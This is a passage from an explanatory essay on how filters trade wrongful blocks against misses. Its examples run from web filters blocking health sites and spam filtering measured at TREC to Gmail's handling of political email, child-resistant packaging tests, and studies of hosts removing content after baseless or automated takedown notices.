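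The choice of product still affected which sites were blocked. At the loosest setting, the average product blocked 1.4% of health sites, but 5% of the sites were blocked by at least one product. At the strictest setting, the figures were 24% and 63%. If all the products had blocked the same sites, the two figures at each setting would have been equal. The comparison between products is the weaker part of the study, since what counted as a low or high setting varied widely from one product to another.

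This made whoever configured the filter responsible for most of the blocked health information. *Calculating Error Rates For Filtering Software* reports that an informal survey of 20 school and library systems found wide variation in their settings, and that none used the supplier's default. Only one used the loosest level, according to InternetNews. The institutions had evidently chosen their settings, though they can't have known these figures at the time. Resnick called for a "public and open process" for choosing the settings, according to PBS NewsHour's *Internet Filters Can Block Health Information, Study Says* (2002).

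Newspapers that ignored the filter settings could draw opposite conclusions from the same results. Reason's *Different Filters* compared two headlines, "Internet Filters Block Many Useful Sites, Study Finds" in the New York Times and "Study Finds Porn Filters Leave Health Web Sites Accessible" in the Washington Times. The first was accurate for the strictest setting and the second for the loosest. KFF's own summary, *See No Evil* (2002), said that filters could block pornography without much loss of health information, but only when set below their most restrictive levels.

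### Where the losses fell

The 1.4% average was probably negligible for most subjects, but at the same setting the filters blocked about 10% of the health sites that came up in searches for "condoms", "safe sex" or "gay". They blocked 20 to 27% of these sites at the intermediate setting and 50 to 60% at the strictest. "Then you're starting to get into numbers that block access completely," Richardson said in HealthDay's *Net Filters Block Some Health Topics* (2002). The strictest setting also blocked nearly 14% of sites about diabetes diets, so it affected subjects unrelated to sex too, though much less.

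The researchers did not check whether people could find the same information on another site. When a filter blocks one result in ten, most people presumably can. Richardson thought that bad spelling and badly organized pages were far bigger obstacles than filters at their loosest setting. When a filter blocks more than half the results, people have far fewer alternatives, and the blocked pages may be among the most reliable. At their strictest setting, some filters blocked a page on genital herpes from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a federal guide to birth control. Symantec's filter blocked a herpes fact sheet from the National Institutes of Health even at its loosest setting.

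The harm from a wrong block, *W*, varies too much between subjects for a single figure to represent it well. Michael McGee of Planned Parenthood, which provides reproductive health care, pointed out that a girl looking for emergency contraception might not find the information in time to prevent a pregnancy. The filters were blocking the largest share of pages on the subjects where a delay could do the most harm, so multiplying the average blocking rate by the value of an average health page underestimates the total harm.

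### Why strictness buys less and less

Tightening a filter that ranks items well brings diminishing returns. The filter blocks the most suspicious items first, so each time somebody lowers the threshold for blocking, the newly blocked items are less likely to be harmful than the previous ones, and fewer harmful items remain to be caught. In the JAMA study, the loosest setting missed only about 67 of the 516 pornography sites. The strictest setting caught about 20 of those but also blocked more than 550 additional health sites.

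Many of the remaining sites probably escaped for reasons a stricter setting does not address. *Technology-Based Tools for Users*, a chapter from a 2002 National Academies study of children and internet pornography, points out that new pages appear constantly, old ones change, and filtering companies take time to add them to their lists. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, which heard the challenge to the law requiring filters in libraries, found in 2002 that the web was growing by about 1.5 million pages a day. The filtering companies each had between eight and a few dozen people to review pages by hand, so they had little hope of keeping up. If no reviewer has looked at a pornography site and the software has not recognized it, switching on the "swimsuits" category is unlikely to block it.

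The court concluded that the more effective a filter is at blocking a category, the more it will necessarily overblock. It illustrated this with two imaginary filters. The first has a single pornography site on its list and checks it every day, so it never blocks anything wrongly but misses nearly all pornography. The second lets people visit only the Sesame Street website, so it misses nothing but blocks millions of harmless sites. Real filters lie between the two.

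### A stricter filter or a better one

The court's conclusion holds for one filter at different settings, but not necessarily for two different filters. Moving a filter's threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better filter can reduce both.

The difference shows up in tests that the US Department of Justice commissioned for a case about another law, the Child Online Protection Act. The department had to show that filters were not an adequate alternative to the law, so it stood to gain if they performed badly. But the method was sounder than in most earlier tests. Stark's *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering* describes how a team tested filters on random samples of pages from the Google and Microsoft search indexes in 2005 and 2006. The "clean" pages had no nudity and no reference to sex at all, so they should have been easy to recognize.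 These are some of the results for pages from Google's index:

| Filter and setting | Adult pages missed | Clean pages blocked |
|---|---|---|
| SafeEyes | 16.2% | 3.3% |
| Verizon | 41.8% | 9.4% |
| MSN "Pornography" | 16.8% | 19.6% |
| MSN "Teen" | 17.7% | 21.9% |
| AOL "Mature Teen" | 8.9% | 22.6% |

SafeEyes made fewer errors of both kinds than Verizon's filter, so on these pages it was the better choice however one weighs blocked clean pages against missed adult ones. MSN's "Teen" setting blocked more clean pages than its "Pornography" setting but was apparently no better at stopping pornography (it caught 0.9 percentage points fewer adult pages, a difference well within the sampling error). The same was true on Microsoft's index, where "Teen" blocked 18.9% of clean pages and "Pornography" blocked 10.3%.

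The only real trade-off is between SafeEyes and AOL. AOL's filter missed about half as many adult pages as SafeEyes but blocked almost seven times as many clean ones. About 1.1% of the pages in the index were adult, so in 10,000 random pages AOL's filter would stop about 8 more adult pages than SafeEyes and block about 1,900 more clean ones. That is roughly 240 more clean pages blocked for each extra adult page stopped, whereas Stark calculated AOL's overall ratio as only 22 or 23 to 1.

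The ratio would be much lower for someone who mostly looked at results of popular searches, about 14% of which were adult. Among those results, AOL's filter blocked about 27 more clean results than SafeEyes for each extra adult result it caught. The figures are two decades old, so they can't be used to judge filters now on sale. But a school unhappy with the number of misses should still find out whether another product makes fewer errors of both kinds before it tightens the one it has. Tightening takes a few minutes and has few drawbacks that the school will notice, whereas changing products takes money and work.

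### The case for strictness with children

Supporters of filters thought the JAMA study vindicated them. David Burt, who had collected the library incidents in *Dangerous Access* and was by then the spokesman for the filter company N2H2, said the products blocked pornography effectively and only "a little of what they're not supposed to block", according to Women's eNews' *Internet Filters Screen Out Health Information*. Donna Rice Hughes, president of the internet safety campaign group Enough Is Enough, said the results showed that filters were working. The figures for the loosest setting support both of them, and those for the intermediate setting arguably do too. But the strictest setting blocked 24% of health sites, which is hard to describe as "a little".

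Hughes also argued that children were not safe with unrestricted access. In terms of the rule, this is a claim that *M* is very large, and if it is large enough, even 90 to 1 is acceptable. Whether it is depends partly on how much harm a block prevents. Nancy Willard, who taught children to use the internet safely, said that a filter gave "about two minutes of protection on an unsupervised computer". If a teenager can get round the filter that quickly, blocking one more site achieves little. The Kaiser report also found that young people searching for health information did not often come across pornography by accident.

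The better argument for strict settings concerns *W*, which is very low for small children. Some internet providers went as far as the court's Sesame Street example and let children see only vetted pages. The National Academies considered this suitable for families whose children had fairly predictable needs, but warned that it could be too limiting for anyone with broader needs. A six-year-old loses nothing by being unable to open a page about condoms, but for a 16-year-old the loss can be serious. In a 2001 Kaiser survey, almost 40% of adolescents had searched for information on a sexual health topic. Nearly half of the 15- to 17-year-olds who had looked for health information online said that a filter had blocked them from a site that was not pornographic.

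Under the same rule, the six-year-old should therefore have a strict filter and the 16-year-old a looser one, even if a miss is equally bad for both. The National Academies saw no technical obstacle to giving a district's elementary and high schools different settings, only the cost. A district that prefers a single setting has to decide which pupils to set it for. If its only concern is pornography and it chooses the strictest setting to protect the youngest, it accepts that its teenagers will lose access to about 90 health sites for each extra pornography site it blocks.

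## Measuring both kinds of error

After choosing a setting for its filter, a school still has to find out how often the filter is wrong. The obvious check is to review what the filter has blocked, and the share of mistakes found that way depends heavily on how common harmful material is.

### Rare harms and false alarms

Suppose a filter catches 99% of harmful items and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and one item in 1,000 is harmful. Among 100,000 items, 100 are harmful, and the filter flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 harmless items. So 999 of its 1,098 flags, about 91%, are wrong.

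The same filter would do far better on email, because so much email is spam. *TREC 2005 Spam Track* (Cormack and Lynam, 2005) describes a combined set of test mail with 205,353 legitimate messages and 113,129 spam messages. The filter would flag about 112,000 of those spam messages and about 2,050 of the legitimate ones, so fewer than 2% of its flags would be wrong.

There is a quick way to do this calculation for any filter:

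odds that a flagged item is harmful = odds that any item is harmful × (share of harmful items flagged / share of harmless items flagged)

For this filter, the last term is 99% divided by 1%, or 99. When one item in 1,000 is harmful, the odds that an item is harmful are 1 to 999 before filtering, and a flag raises them to 99 to 999, or about 1 to 10. For half the flags to be correct, the filter would have to wrongly flag only about 0.1% of harmless items while still catching 99% of harmful ones.

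A single accuracy figure doesn't show this. When one item in 1,000 is harmful, the filter classifies about 99% of items correctly, but a filter that never flagged anything would classify about 99.9% correctly. Virus Bulletin's *Measuring and marketing spam filter accuracy* (2005) therefore treats two numbers as critical: the percentage of legitimate messages that a filter wrongly marks as spam and the percentage of spam that it misses.

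### How spam filtering came to count lost mail

In his influential essay *A Plan for Spam* (2002), the programmer Paul Graham argued for treating the two errors differently, because he thought that missing a legitimate email was about ten times as bad for most users as receiving a spam message. He had spent about six months writing rules to recognize spam, and the first ones worked well. Looking for the word "click" alone caught 79.7% of his spam and wrongly flagged 1.2% of his legitimate mail. But the last few percent of spam were very hard to catch, and each time he made the rules stricter, they wrongly flagged more legitimate mail.

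Graham wrote a program that learned from about 4,000 spam messages and 4,000 legitimate ones. It counted how often each word appeared in each collection, then used the 15 most informative words in a new message to estimate the probability that it was spam. To reduce false positives, he doubled the counts from legitimate mail, so a word had to be more than twice as common in spam before it counted against a message. The program treated a message as spam if the probability was above 90%. The decision rule gives almost the same threshold, 91%, when a wrong block is ten times as bad as a miss. Graham said the exact threshold hardly mattered because few messages scored near the middle.

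Graham reported that the filter missed fewer than 5 in 1,000 spam messages and had no false positives. But as a rule of thumb, someone who checks *n* items and finds no errors can be fairly confident only that the true error rate is below 3/*n*. Even if Graham had tested all 4,000 or so legitimate messages in his collection, the filter could still have been blocking one in 1,300. He was also filtering his own mail, in which "Lisp", the name of a programming language, almost guaranteed that a message was legitimate. He considered this an advantage and wanted every user to have a personal filter, but his figures don't show how well one filter would work for everybody.

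In a follow-up essay, *Better Bayesian Filtering*, Graham compared his filter with a similar one from 1998, which had caught 92% of spam and wrongly flagged 1.16% of legitimate mail. His own caught 99.5% and wrongly flagged less than 0.03%. Comparing only the spam caught would show a useful improvement but miss how much less legitimate mail Graham's filter lost. Someone who receives 20 legitimate messages a day would lose about 85 a year with the older filter and about two with Graham's, a difference that probably decides whether people keep a filter on.

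#### The TREC tests

From 2005 to 2007, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of public tests run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, included a competition for spam filters. Its main measures were the same two error rates, called "ham misclassification percentage" and "spam misclassification percentage" ("ham" is legitimate mail). Adding more spam to the test changes overall accuracy but neither of these rates.

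According to Cormack and Lynam's *TREC 2005 Spam Track Overview*, the organizers gave each filter messages one at a time, in the order they had arrived. The filter labeled each message ham (legitimate) or spam and gave it a score. The organizers then gave the filter the correct label, which people had decided beforehand. They could later use the scores to calculate what both error rates would have been at any threshold.

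The organizers put much effort into establishing the correct label for each message. Virus Bulletin's *The TREC 2005 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2006) warns that a lack of complaints from users is not enough to show that a filter classified a message correctly. It also says that removing messages that are hard to classify creates an unacceptable bias, since a filter will look better on what is left. Cormack's *The TREC 2006 Spam Filter Evaluation Track* (2007) explains that the 2006 round used new collections of mail but kept the 2005 method as its baseline, under the name "immediate feedback". Real users correct a filter late or not at all, so filters may well have done better in this test than they would in an ordinary mailbox.

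The first two columns of the table give NIST's published results for one filter, SpamProbe, at different thresholds. The last column is a calculation that assumes equal amounts of spam and legitimate mail.

| Legitimate mail lost | Spam missed | Extra spam caught for each extra legitimate message lost, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 15.30% | – |
| 0.10% | 2.77% | about 139 |
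| 1% | 0.65% | about 2.4 |
| 10% | 0.11% | about 0.06 |

If losing a real message is ten times as bad as receiving a spam message, SpamProbe should be set to lose about 0.1% of legitimate mail. Raising the loss rate from 0.01% to 0.1% to catch more spam is well worthwhile, but raising it further to 1% is not.

The top row is the least certain. The plausible range for its 15.30% is 2.19% to 59.28%, compared with only 0.57% to 0.73% for the 0.65%. At the strictest protection for legitimate mail, the threshold depends on the one real message in 10,000 that looks most like spam, so a few odd messages can move it a long way. Measuring rarer errors requires checking more items.

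#### The spam folder

Most mail services put suspected spam in a separate folder instead of deleting it, so the recipient can still rescue a wrongly blocked message.

But the folder helps only if people look in it, and Graham argued that users tend to ignore everything a very good filter catches. His filter loses far fewer real messages than the 1998 filter, but each one is much harder to find. If someone receives 20 spam messages for every real one, the 1998 filter's spam folder would contain one real message among about 1,600 spam messages, while Graham's would contain one among at least 66,000.

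A programmer with such a 20-to-1 ratio had already given up on filtering. In diary @ telent's *Paul Graham, A Plan for Spam* (2002), he wrote that deleting spam from his inbox by hand was easier than searching a spam folder for the few real messages in it. Twilio's *Presidential Campaigns Are Not Hitting Their Mark With Their Email Outreach* notes that many users never check their spam folder and that Gmail deletes its contents after 30 days by default. Anyone who gives wrong blocks little weight because they are reversible should therefore find out how many people actually reverse.

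### Verizon blocks European mail

On 22 December 2004, Verizon, an American internet provider with about four million customers, installed new central spam filters that refused email from many large European providers. It also blocked mail from China and New Zealand, according to EDRi's *Verizon blocks European e-mail* (2005). The refused messages never reached Verizon's customers, not even in a spam folder. European providers asked Verizon to put their servers on an allowlist, with only partial success. People who ran their own mail servers had no chance of getting through.

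Customers sued Verizon. Their lawyer, Michael Boni, believed the company had decided to block whole regions because its servers couldn't cope with the rise in mail before the holidays. He also said it had handled complaints badly (Redmond Channel Partner, *Verizon Offers Refunds to Customers for Spam Filter Snafus*, 2006). MediaPost reported that a Verizon spokesperson denied this account.

In 2006 Verizon proposed a settlement with customers whose legitimate mail it had blocked, according to Chief Marketer's *Verizon Settles Over Spam Blocking*. Those customers could claim $3.50 for each month affected, up to $28 for mail from Asia and $21 for mail from Europe. The seven people who had brought the cases would get $1,000 each, and their lawyers would get $1.4 million. Verizon also agreed to change its methods so that more legitimate mail would arrive. The refund put a price on wrong blocks,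 which is rare, but the amount didn't depend on whether a customer had missed a newsletter or a job offer.

If 1% of customers' legitimate mail came from the blocked providers, refusing all of it would raise the average share of legitimate mail lost by only about one percentage point, even though a customer whose family used one of those providers lost all of their family's mail.

### Campaign mail in the 2020 election

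Measuring error rates by group has been most contentious with American political email. In *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms* (2022), Iqbal, Khan and colleagues tested how Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo treated campaign messages before the 2020 election. They opened 102 accounts, 34 on each service, and subscribed them to the mailing lists of both presidential candidates, 78 Senate candidates and 156 House candidates. Between July and November 2020, the accounts received 318,108 emails.

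On each service the team left 22 accounts untouched and used the other 12 to test how the filter responded to its user. They read every message in four of those accounts, regularly moved everything from the inbox to the spam folder in another four, and did the reverse in the last four. Reading the messages made almost no difference. The other results for Gmail and the untouched Outlook accounts were as follows.

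| Accounts | Republican mail in spam | Democratic mail in spam |
|---|---|---|
| Gmail, untouched | 67.6% | 8.2% |
| Gmail, after moving all spam to the inbox | 5.3% | 0% |
| Gmail, after moving the whole inbox to spam | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Outlook, untouched | 75.4% | 95.8% |

Yahoo also leaned against Democrats, by 14.2 percentage points. Axios' *Gmail filters more likely to weed out GOP emails* (2022) reported that Gmail was "more than 50% more likely" to mark a Republican email as spam. The article misreported a gap of 59 percentage points as a ratio. Gmail was about eight times as likely to mark a Republican email as spam as a Democratic one.

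To test whether differences in the parties' mail explained the results, the team paired Republican and Democratic messages that were similar in length, readability, use of capitals, and numbers of links and images. In separate comparisons, they paired messages with similar vocabulary on the same topics. The gap on Gmail was usually about as large as before, and it stayed above 40 points in every comparison, so these features explain little of it.

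But the researchers couldn't match the pairs on how real recipients had reacted to each sender, because they couldn't see those reactions. They accepted that the filters might have learned from voters who marked certain campaigns' mail as spam, and had no reason to think any company had set out to favor a party. Gmail also sent a larger share of both parties' mail to spam in weeks when the parties sent more. That is consistent with a filter that reacts to heavy mailing, but it doesn't show that Republicans mailed more aggressively.

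The study also can't show which filter made more mistakes. Every TREC message had a correct answer, but these accounts had no real owners, so nobody knew which messages were wanted. If spam means mail that the recipient never asked for, none of this was spam, every block was a false positive, and Outlook did far worse than the other service in the table, for both parties. Google defines spam as whatever the user doesn't want. By that definition, the study found a large difference in treatment but couldn't measure an error rate.

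When the accusation resurfaced in 2025, Google said that Gmail relies on signals such as how often people mark a sender's mail as spam, and that it applies these equally to all senders regardless of ideology (Axios, *FTC chair warns Google not to discriminate against GOP email*, 2025). This could be true and still fit the study's results, because a uniform rule will block one group more if that group's mail draws more complaints. Such a rule could also block wanted mail from a careful campaign whose advertising agency has less careful clients, since Google said that it considered the agency's record too.

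#### The dispute up to 2026

In September 2022 Google began a pilot program for political senders. Under its proposal to the Federal Election Commission, which regulates campaign finance, Gmail would filter participants' mail mainly by direct feedback from recipients. As Word to the Wise's *Gmail Program for Election Mail* (2022) describes, it would also tell each campaign what share of its mail reached the inbox. Senders normally lack this figure. Google ended the pilot on 31 January 2023.

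The Republican National Committee (RNC) sued Google in October 2022, alleging that Gmail had diverted its messages to spam for a short period each month from February to September. Google said that the party had never signed up for the pilot. The election commission dismissed a separate complaint in January 2023, and a federal court later dismissed the lawsuit. The Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld the lawsuit's dismissal in January 2026 (*Republican National Committee v. Google Inc*, 2026), largely because the RNC was not a Gmail user and filtering is a service to Gmail's users. The judges also feared that a duty of care towards senders would deter useful spam filtering. They did not decide whether the filter had been accurate.

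Meanwhile, a new complaint concerned Gmail's treatment of mail from WinRed, the main Republican platform for online donations. In August 2025 the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson (2025), warned Google's parent company in *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail* that partisan filtering might break consumer protection law. He relied on press reports and complaints, and gave no error rates. The security journalist Brian Krebs (2025) reported a different explanation from experts who track spam worldwide, that WinRed's mailing methods had become much more like a spammer's than those of ActBlue, its Democratic counterpart. Part of the evidence was that messages with WinRed links reached spam traps, addresses that exist only to catch senders who mail people without permission, about four times as often as messages with ActBlue links. The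 Washington Examiner's *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam* cites this finding but argues that it doesn't address Google's power over political mail.

Later evidence suggests that some of the blocks were nevertheless mistakes. Barrabi (2026), in *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year*, reported that Google stopped using a popular blacklist in September 2025 because it was flagging emails improperly. Barrabi also described a July 2026 study in which the economists Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell estimated that filtering by Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo had cost Republicans 142,126 first-time donations in 2025, worth $117 million. That is about $820 per donation, which seems high for a first online gift unless the estimate includes later gifts from the same people. The number of missing donations is the more useful figure because,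 unlike complaint rates, it measures wanted mail that didn't arrive. But it doesn't count the unwanted appeals that the same filters kept from other people.

In September 2026 Google opened a new program for political senders. Greenwood (2026), in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*, lists conditions including identity checks and a spam rate below 0.3% over 14 days. Despite that title, Google may still filter mail from verified senders, according to CaptainDNS's *Gmail verifies the sender, not the desire to receive those emails*. Campaign strategists still expected the program to matter. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026), the Democrat Kenneth Pennington called it a "VIP lane". The Republican Amanda Elliott said it might finally show whether her party's emails went to spam because of politics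 or poor mailing practices.

Google tells bulk senders that their spam rate is the percentage of their messages that recipients mark as spam by hand. That measures unwanted mail that got through the filter, but not wanted mail that went to the spam folder. A sender whose messages mostly go to spam could have a low spam rate because few people saw them. Settling Elliott's question would require asking a sample of subscribers from each party's lists which of the filtered messages they had wanted.

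### Testing a bottle cap on two groups

American rules for child-resistant packaging require manufacturers to test for both errors before they sell a product: packages that small children can open and packages that adults can't. The law dates from 1970 and covers many medicines and household chemicals.

Testers start with a panel of 50 children aged 42 to 51 months, who have ten minutes to open the package. Partway through, the testers show them how and tell them they may use their teeth, according to a guide from CHPA (2025), the trade association for over-the-counter medicines. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2015), the package passes if at least 85% of the children fail to open it before the demonstration and at least 80% still have not opened it by the end of the test. If the result is inconclusive, testers add groups of 50, up to 200 children in all. With 50 children, chance alone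 can easily move the result by ten percentage points, so a package close to the limit needs to be tested with more children.

A separate panel of 100 adults aged 50 to 70 then has to open the package and, if it is meant to be closed again, close it properly. They get five minutes for a first attempt and one minute for a second. At least 90% must succeed.

A package can therefore be legal even if up to a fifth of the children open it after a demonstration and up to a tenth of the older adults can't. Both limits are public, and a manufacturer can't make up for failing one test by doing well in the other. The method also avoids the base-rate problem, because the testers know beforehand which people should be able to open the package.

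Until the 1990s the adult panel consisted of people aged 18 to 45. Adults had complained since 1970 that some packages were too hard to open, according to Packaging World's *Elder-Friendly Rules May Eliminate Some Child-Resistant Packages*. But a cap that people with arthritis couldn't open could easily pass with a panel of 30-year-olds. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) first proposed testing up to 400 adults aged 60 to 75. The final rule, published in July 1995, required 100 adults aged 50 to 70, presumably an easier test to pass. The rule took effect a year later, and a general exemption gave manufacturers until January 1998 to comply, as The Rose Sheet's *Child-resistant packaging rule* reported.

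The commission concluded that if packages were easier to use, more people would buy them and use them properly, so it did not see the change as trading children's safety for adults' convenience. EPA, the environmental regulator, agreed and expected the change to reduce children's injuries from pesticides. If a grandparent leaves a difficult cap off, the package protects nobody, although it would still pass the children's test. A safeguard that blocks too many legitimate users can therefore increase the harm it is meant to prevent, and a test for that harm alone will not detect the increase.

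One commissioner predicted in a statement published by CPSC (1995) that more effective packaging would reduce deaths as well as injuries. The panels cannot confirm this, since they test only whether people can open a closed package. To find out how many children's lives the packaging saves, researchers have to use records of real poisonings and allow for other changes, such as safer medicines and better treatment. A fall in deaths after 1970 would not by itself show that the caps had caused it, nor would a fall after 1995 show that the panel of older adults had.

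Because some households have no young children, the rules also let manufacturers sell one size of most products in ordinary packaging. Manufacturers must label that size "This package for households without young children" and also offer popular sizes in child-resistant packaging (CPSC's *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs*). Prescription drugs and strong drain cleaners are exceptions.

### What to sample

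A filter's operator can't assemble its users into two panels, so it has to check real traffic. The easiest way to start is to review a random sample of blocked items. For the filter at the beginning of this section, about 91 of every 100 blocks would be mistakes, so even a small sample would expose the problem. Multiplying the share of mistakes in the sample by the total number of blocks estimates how much legitimate use the filter is stopping.

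Misses are much harder to find. The same filter lets 98,902 of the 100,000 items through, and only one of them is harmful. Someone who checked 1,000 of these at random would almost certainly find no harmful items. By the rule of thumb for zero errors, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%, or about 300 harmful items, three times as many as there were to begin with. The operator can improve the odds of finding misses by checking more of the items that scored just below the threshold and giving each of them less weight in the estimate. But that won't reveal harmful items that the filter scored as clearly harmless. To estimate those, the operator also needs test items with known correct answers, as in TREC.

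Both samples must be large enough to break down by group, or the operator will miss a failure like Verizon's. If a group produces 1% of the traffic, a random sample of 1,000 items will include about ten from that group, too few to reveal anything but a very high error rate. Taking extra items from the group solves this, but the operator must then know who belongs to it, which may mean collecting information that users would rather keep private.

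An operator whose staff have time to check 1,000 items has to decide how many to take from the blocked items, where mistakes are easy to find, and how many from the allowed items, where a day's work may turn up nothing. Checking more items from a small group leaves fewer checks for everyone else, even though that group may have the highest error rate.

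## Who is blamed for which mistake

An operator that has measured both kinds of error will usually start by reducing the one it is held responsible for. For companies that host other people's posts, pictures or websites, that is often the failure to remove something harmful. A host that can be sued over a user's post, but loses almost nothing by deleting it, has a good reason to delete lawful posts as well. Legal scholars call this collateral censorship, in which one party suppresses another's speech to protect itself from liability.

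### What the host stands to lose

Suppose someone complains to a host that a post is illegal and, after careful review, the chance that it is illegal looks like 1%. (All numbers here are invented.) If the post is illegal and stays up, it does $10,000 of damage, which the host must pay the victim in full. If the post is lawful and the host deletes it, the author and readers lose something worth $500, while the host loses $1 of business. The host could also pay a lawyer $50 to find out for certain.

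| The host's choice | Expected cost to the host | Expected cost to everyone, including the host |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the post up | $100 | $100 |
| Delete it | about $1 | about $496 |
| Pay the lawyer, then act on the answer | $50 | $50 |

The host will delete the post without asking the lawyer, which is by far the worst of the three choices for everyone combined. The host deletes too much because the $500 loss falls on other people. The detector is not at fault, since 1% is the correct probability, and the compensation is not too high, since it equals the damage.

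A wrong block costs the host itself $1 and a miss costs it $10,000, so under the earlier decision rule it will delete any post with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being illegal. If it also had to bear the $500, that threshold would rise to nearly 5%. A better detector would leave fewer posts in doubt, but the host would still delete any post that remained even slightly doubtful. It also has no reason to spend more than about a dollar on resolving the doubt.

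Real hosts may lose more than this when they delete lawful material, because customers can complain or leave. They may also risk less by keeping illegal material, because many complainants never sue. So the argument predicts that hosts will err toward deleting lawful material, but not by how much.

### Complaints about dead authors

A simple way to test hosts is to send them complaints that are plainly wrong. Ahlert, Marsden and Yung (2004) reported a small test from Oxford in *How ‘Liberty’ Disappeared from Cyberspace*. They put part of a chapter of John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* on two websites, one hosted by a major British internet provider and the other by an American one. The chapter defends freedom of the press, and its copyright had expired long ago. They then complained of copyright infringement on behalf of a nonexistent John Stuart Mill Heritage Foundation.

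The British provider removed the page almost immediately. The American one replied with detailed questions (Ahlert, 2004, *How Liberty was lost on the internet*). It also asked the complainant to declare that he was acting in good faith, which US law requires under penalty of perjury, and the Oxford researchers stopped there. They took the contrast as evidence that American law made baseless takedowns harder. But with only one provider in each country, the difference could easily have come from the companies rather than the law. The American provider might also have removed the page once it had the declaration, since nothing in its replies suggested that anyone had looked at the text.

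That last point comes from *The Multatuli Project* (Nas, 2004), which describes a larger test by the Dutch digital-rights group Bits of Freedom. The group uploaded an 1871 text by the Dutch author Multatuli to ten Dutch providers. The first line gave the date, and the last line stated that the work was in the public domain. The group then posed as a legal adviser and wrote from a Hotmail address, claiming that a fictitious society owned the copyright.

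Seven of the ten providers removed the text. One took it down within three hours and told its customer that the infringement was "a fact". It told the complainant that it normally required written proof but had made an exception. Another sent the complainant its customer's address, telephone number and year of birth, which he had not requested. Two providers had a formal questionnaire for copyright complaints, which the complainant answered with a false address and the telephone number of Rotterdam's city hall. Both then gave their customers 48 hours to remove the page.

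The three providers that left the text up had different reasons. XS4ALL had an attorney point out when the author had died, and it was the only provider that showed any sign of having read the page. UPC distrusted the anonymous email address and asked for proof that the society existed. Freeler never dealt with the complaint, so it would presumably have left illegal material up too. Because the test used only baseless complaints, its results can't distinguish a careful host from a negligent one.

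Bits of Freedom also decided beforehand that the invented customers would never reply, to see what providers did when they had to judge alone. Most providers warned the customer first, and a real customer might have objected in time, so the share of such complaints that would succeed against real customers is probably lower than 70%. The result still shows that most of these providers did little to verify the complaint, though doing so would have taken only a minute.

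XS4ALL was careful, possibly because the Church of Scientology had taken it to court in the 1990s over documents on a customer's page. The provider developed its complaint questionnaire during that dispute. The two providers that used nearly identical forms got no benefit from them because they didn't read the answers.

### Rishabh Dara's test in India

In April 2011 the Indian government issued rules that gave hosts and search engines 36 hours to act on a complaint. A company that failed to act could lose its protection from liability for its users' material. The rules banned "disparaging" and "grossly harmful" content, among other things, but did not define these terms. For *Intermediary Liability in India*, Dara (2011) sent deliberately flawed complaints to seven well-known companies, which he did not name. Six of them removed material.

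Several recipients of Dara's complaints removed more than he had asked for. He complained to one news site about a single comment on the movement for a separate state of Telangana, which condemned violence and questioned the movement's leaders. About three days later, the site had removed all 15 comments under the article, including one that merely asked whether the rioters were really students. A search engine argued that the rules did not apply to it, but still removed three gambling-related websites from its results, each with more than 2,000 pages. One offered no gambling and only published papers on the mathematics of games of chance.

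The incentive was unusually clear at another news site. Dara objected to a reader's comment in favour of legal gambling and to one of the site's own articles on gambling. The site kept the article, defending it as a legitimate view on a public issue, but deleted the reader's comment and the seven comments below it, some of which argued against gambling. The company could evidently recognize lawful discussion of gambling, but made the effort only for its own work.

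The one refusal came from a company whose website described a baby's nappy. Dara had claimed that nappies harm children because prolonged wetness causes rashes. The company's lawyers called the complaint frivolous and threatened to sue him. The complaint was the silliest of the set, and the company also had a product to defend and could afford lawyers.

Dara chose the seven companies by criteria he did not publish and sent them different complaints, so six out of seven is not an estimate for Indian companies in general. Two of the gambling websites may well have been partly illegal. One of the six companies rejected his complaint in writing, and the links may have disappeared from its results only because it bought its search service from another company in the test. If so, one decision was counted twice, but the case would also show that a company can refuse to remove something and still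 lose it because its supplier was more cautious.

None of the three tests compared the same hosts under different laws, so they can't show how much of the deletion came from fear of liability and how much from laziness or understaffing. These causes partly overlap in the payoff table, because a host that had to pay for wrong deletions would find it worthwhile to hire someone to read the complaints.

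### A hundred million copyright notices

We can also learn little from invented complaints about the ones hosts normally receive. In *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) examined real complaints sent under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 American law. The law protects a host from liability for its users' infringements if, among other things, the host promptly removes material when a copyright owner sends a valid notice. Lawyers call this conditional protection a safe harbour.

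The researchers drew a random sample from more than 108 million removal requests that companies had sent to a public archive over six months. The margin of error they give implies a sample of about 1,800. Nearly all the requests concerned Google's web search, and all those in the sample appeared to come from automated systems. Law students at Berkeley and the lead researchers checked the sample by hand.

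In 4.2% of the requests, the targeted material clearly did not match the work it had supposedly copied. That would be about 4.5 million requests across the whole archive, plausibly between 2 and 7 million. Another 28.4% raised doubts for some other reason. More than 15% of all requests may not have identified the work or the alleged copy well enough, and 7.3% might have concerned fair use, the American exception for purposes such as criticism and parody.

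These figures can't be added together to show that a third of the requests were mistaken, because a badly formatted request can concern a real pirated film, and a possible fair-use defence may fail in court. A critique on a University of Akron blog called the study narrow and misleading and objected to headlines about the "nearly 30%" of questionable requests. The objection to the headlines seems fair. The figure to use for plain errors is 4.2%, though it counts bad requests rather than wrongful removals, since Google may have rejected some of them. Google helped fund the study but had no say in its methods or results.

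Requests about Google's image search, sampled separately, were much worse, with 70.2% raising serious questions. One person, whom the researchers called Ella Miller, had sent nearly 53% of the sample, and none of her requests concerned copyright. Without them, 36.8% of the requests were still questionable. Most requests in the sample came from individuals and small businesses, and they more often targeted blogs and social media posts than file-sharing sites. Karaganis told TorrentFreak, in *28% of Piracy Takedown Requests Are “Questionable”*, that human senders made more mistakes on average than automated ones. In his view, the problem with automation was its volume, which had made meaningful human review difficult or impossible.

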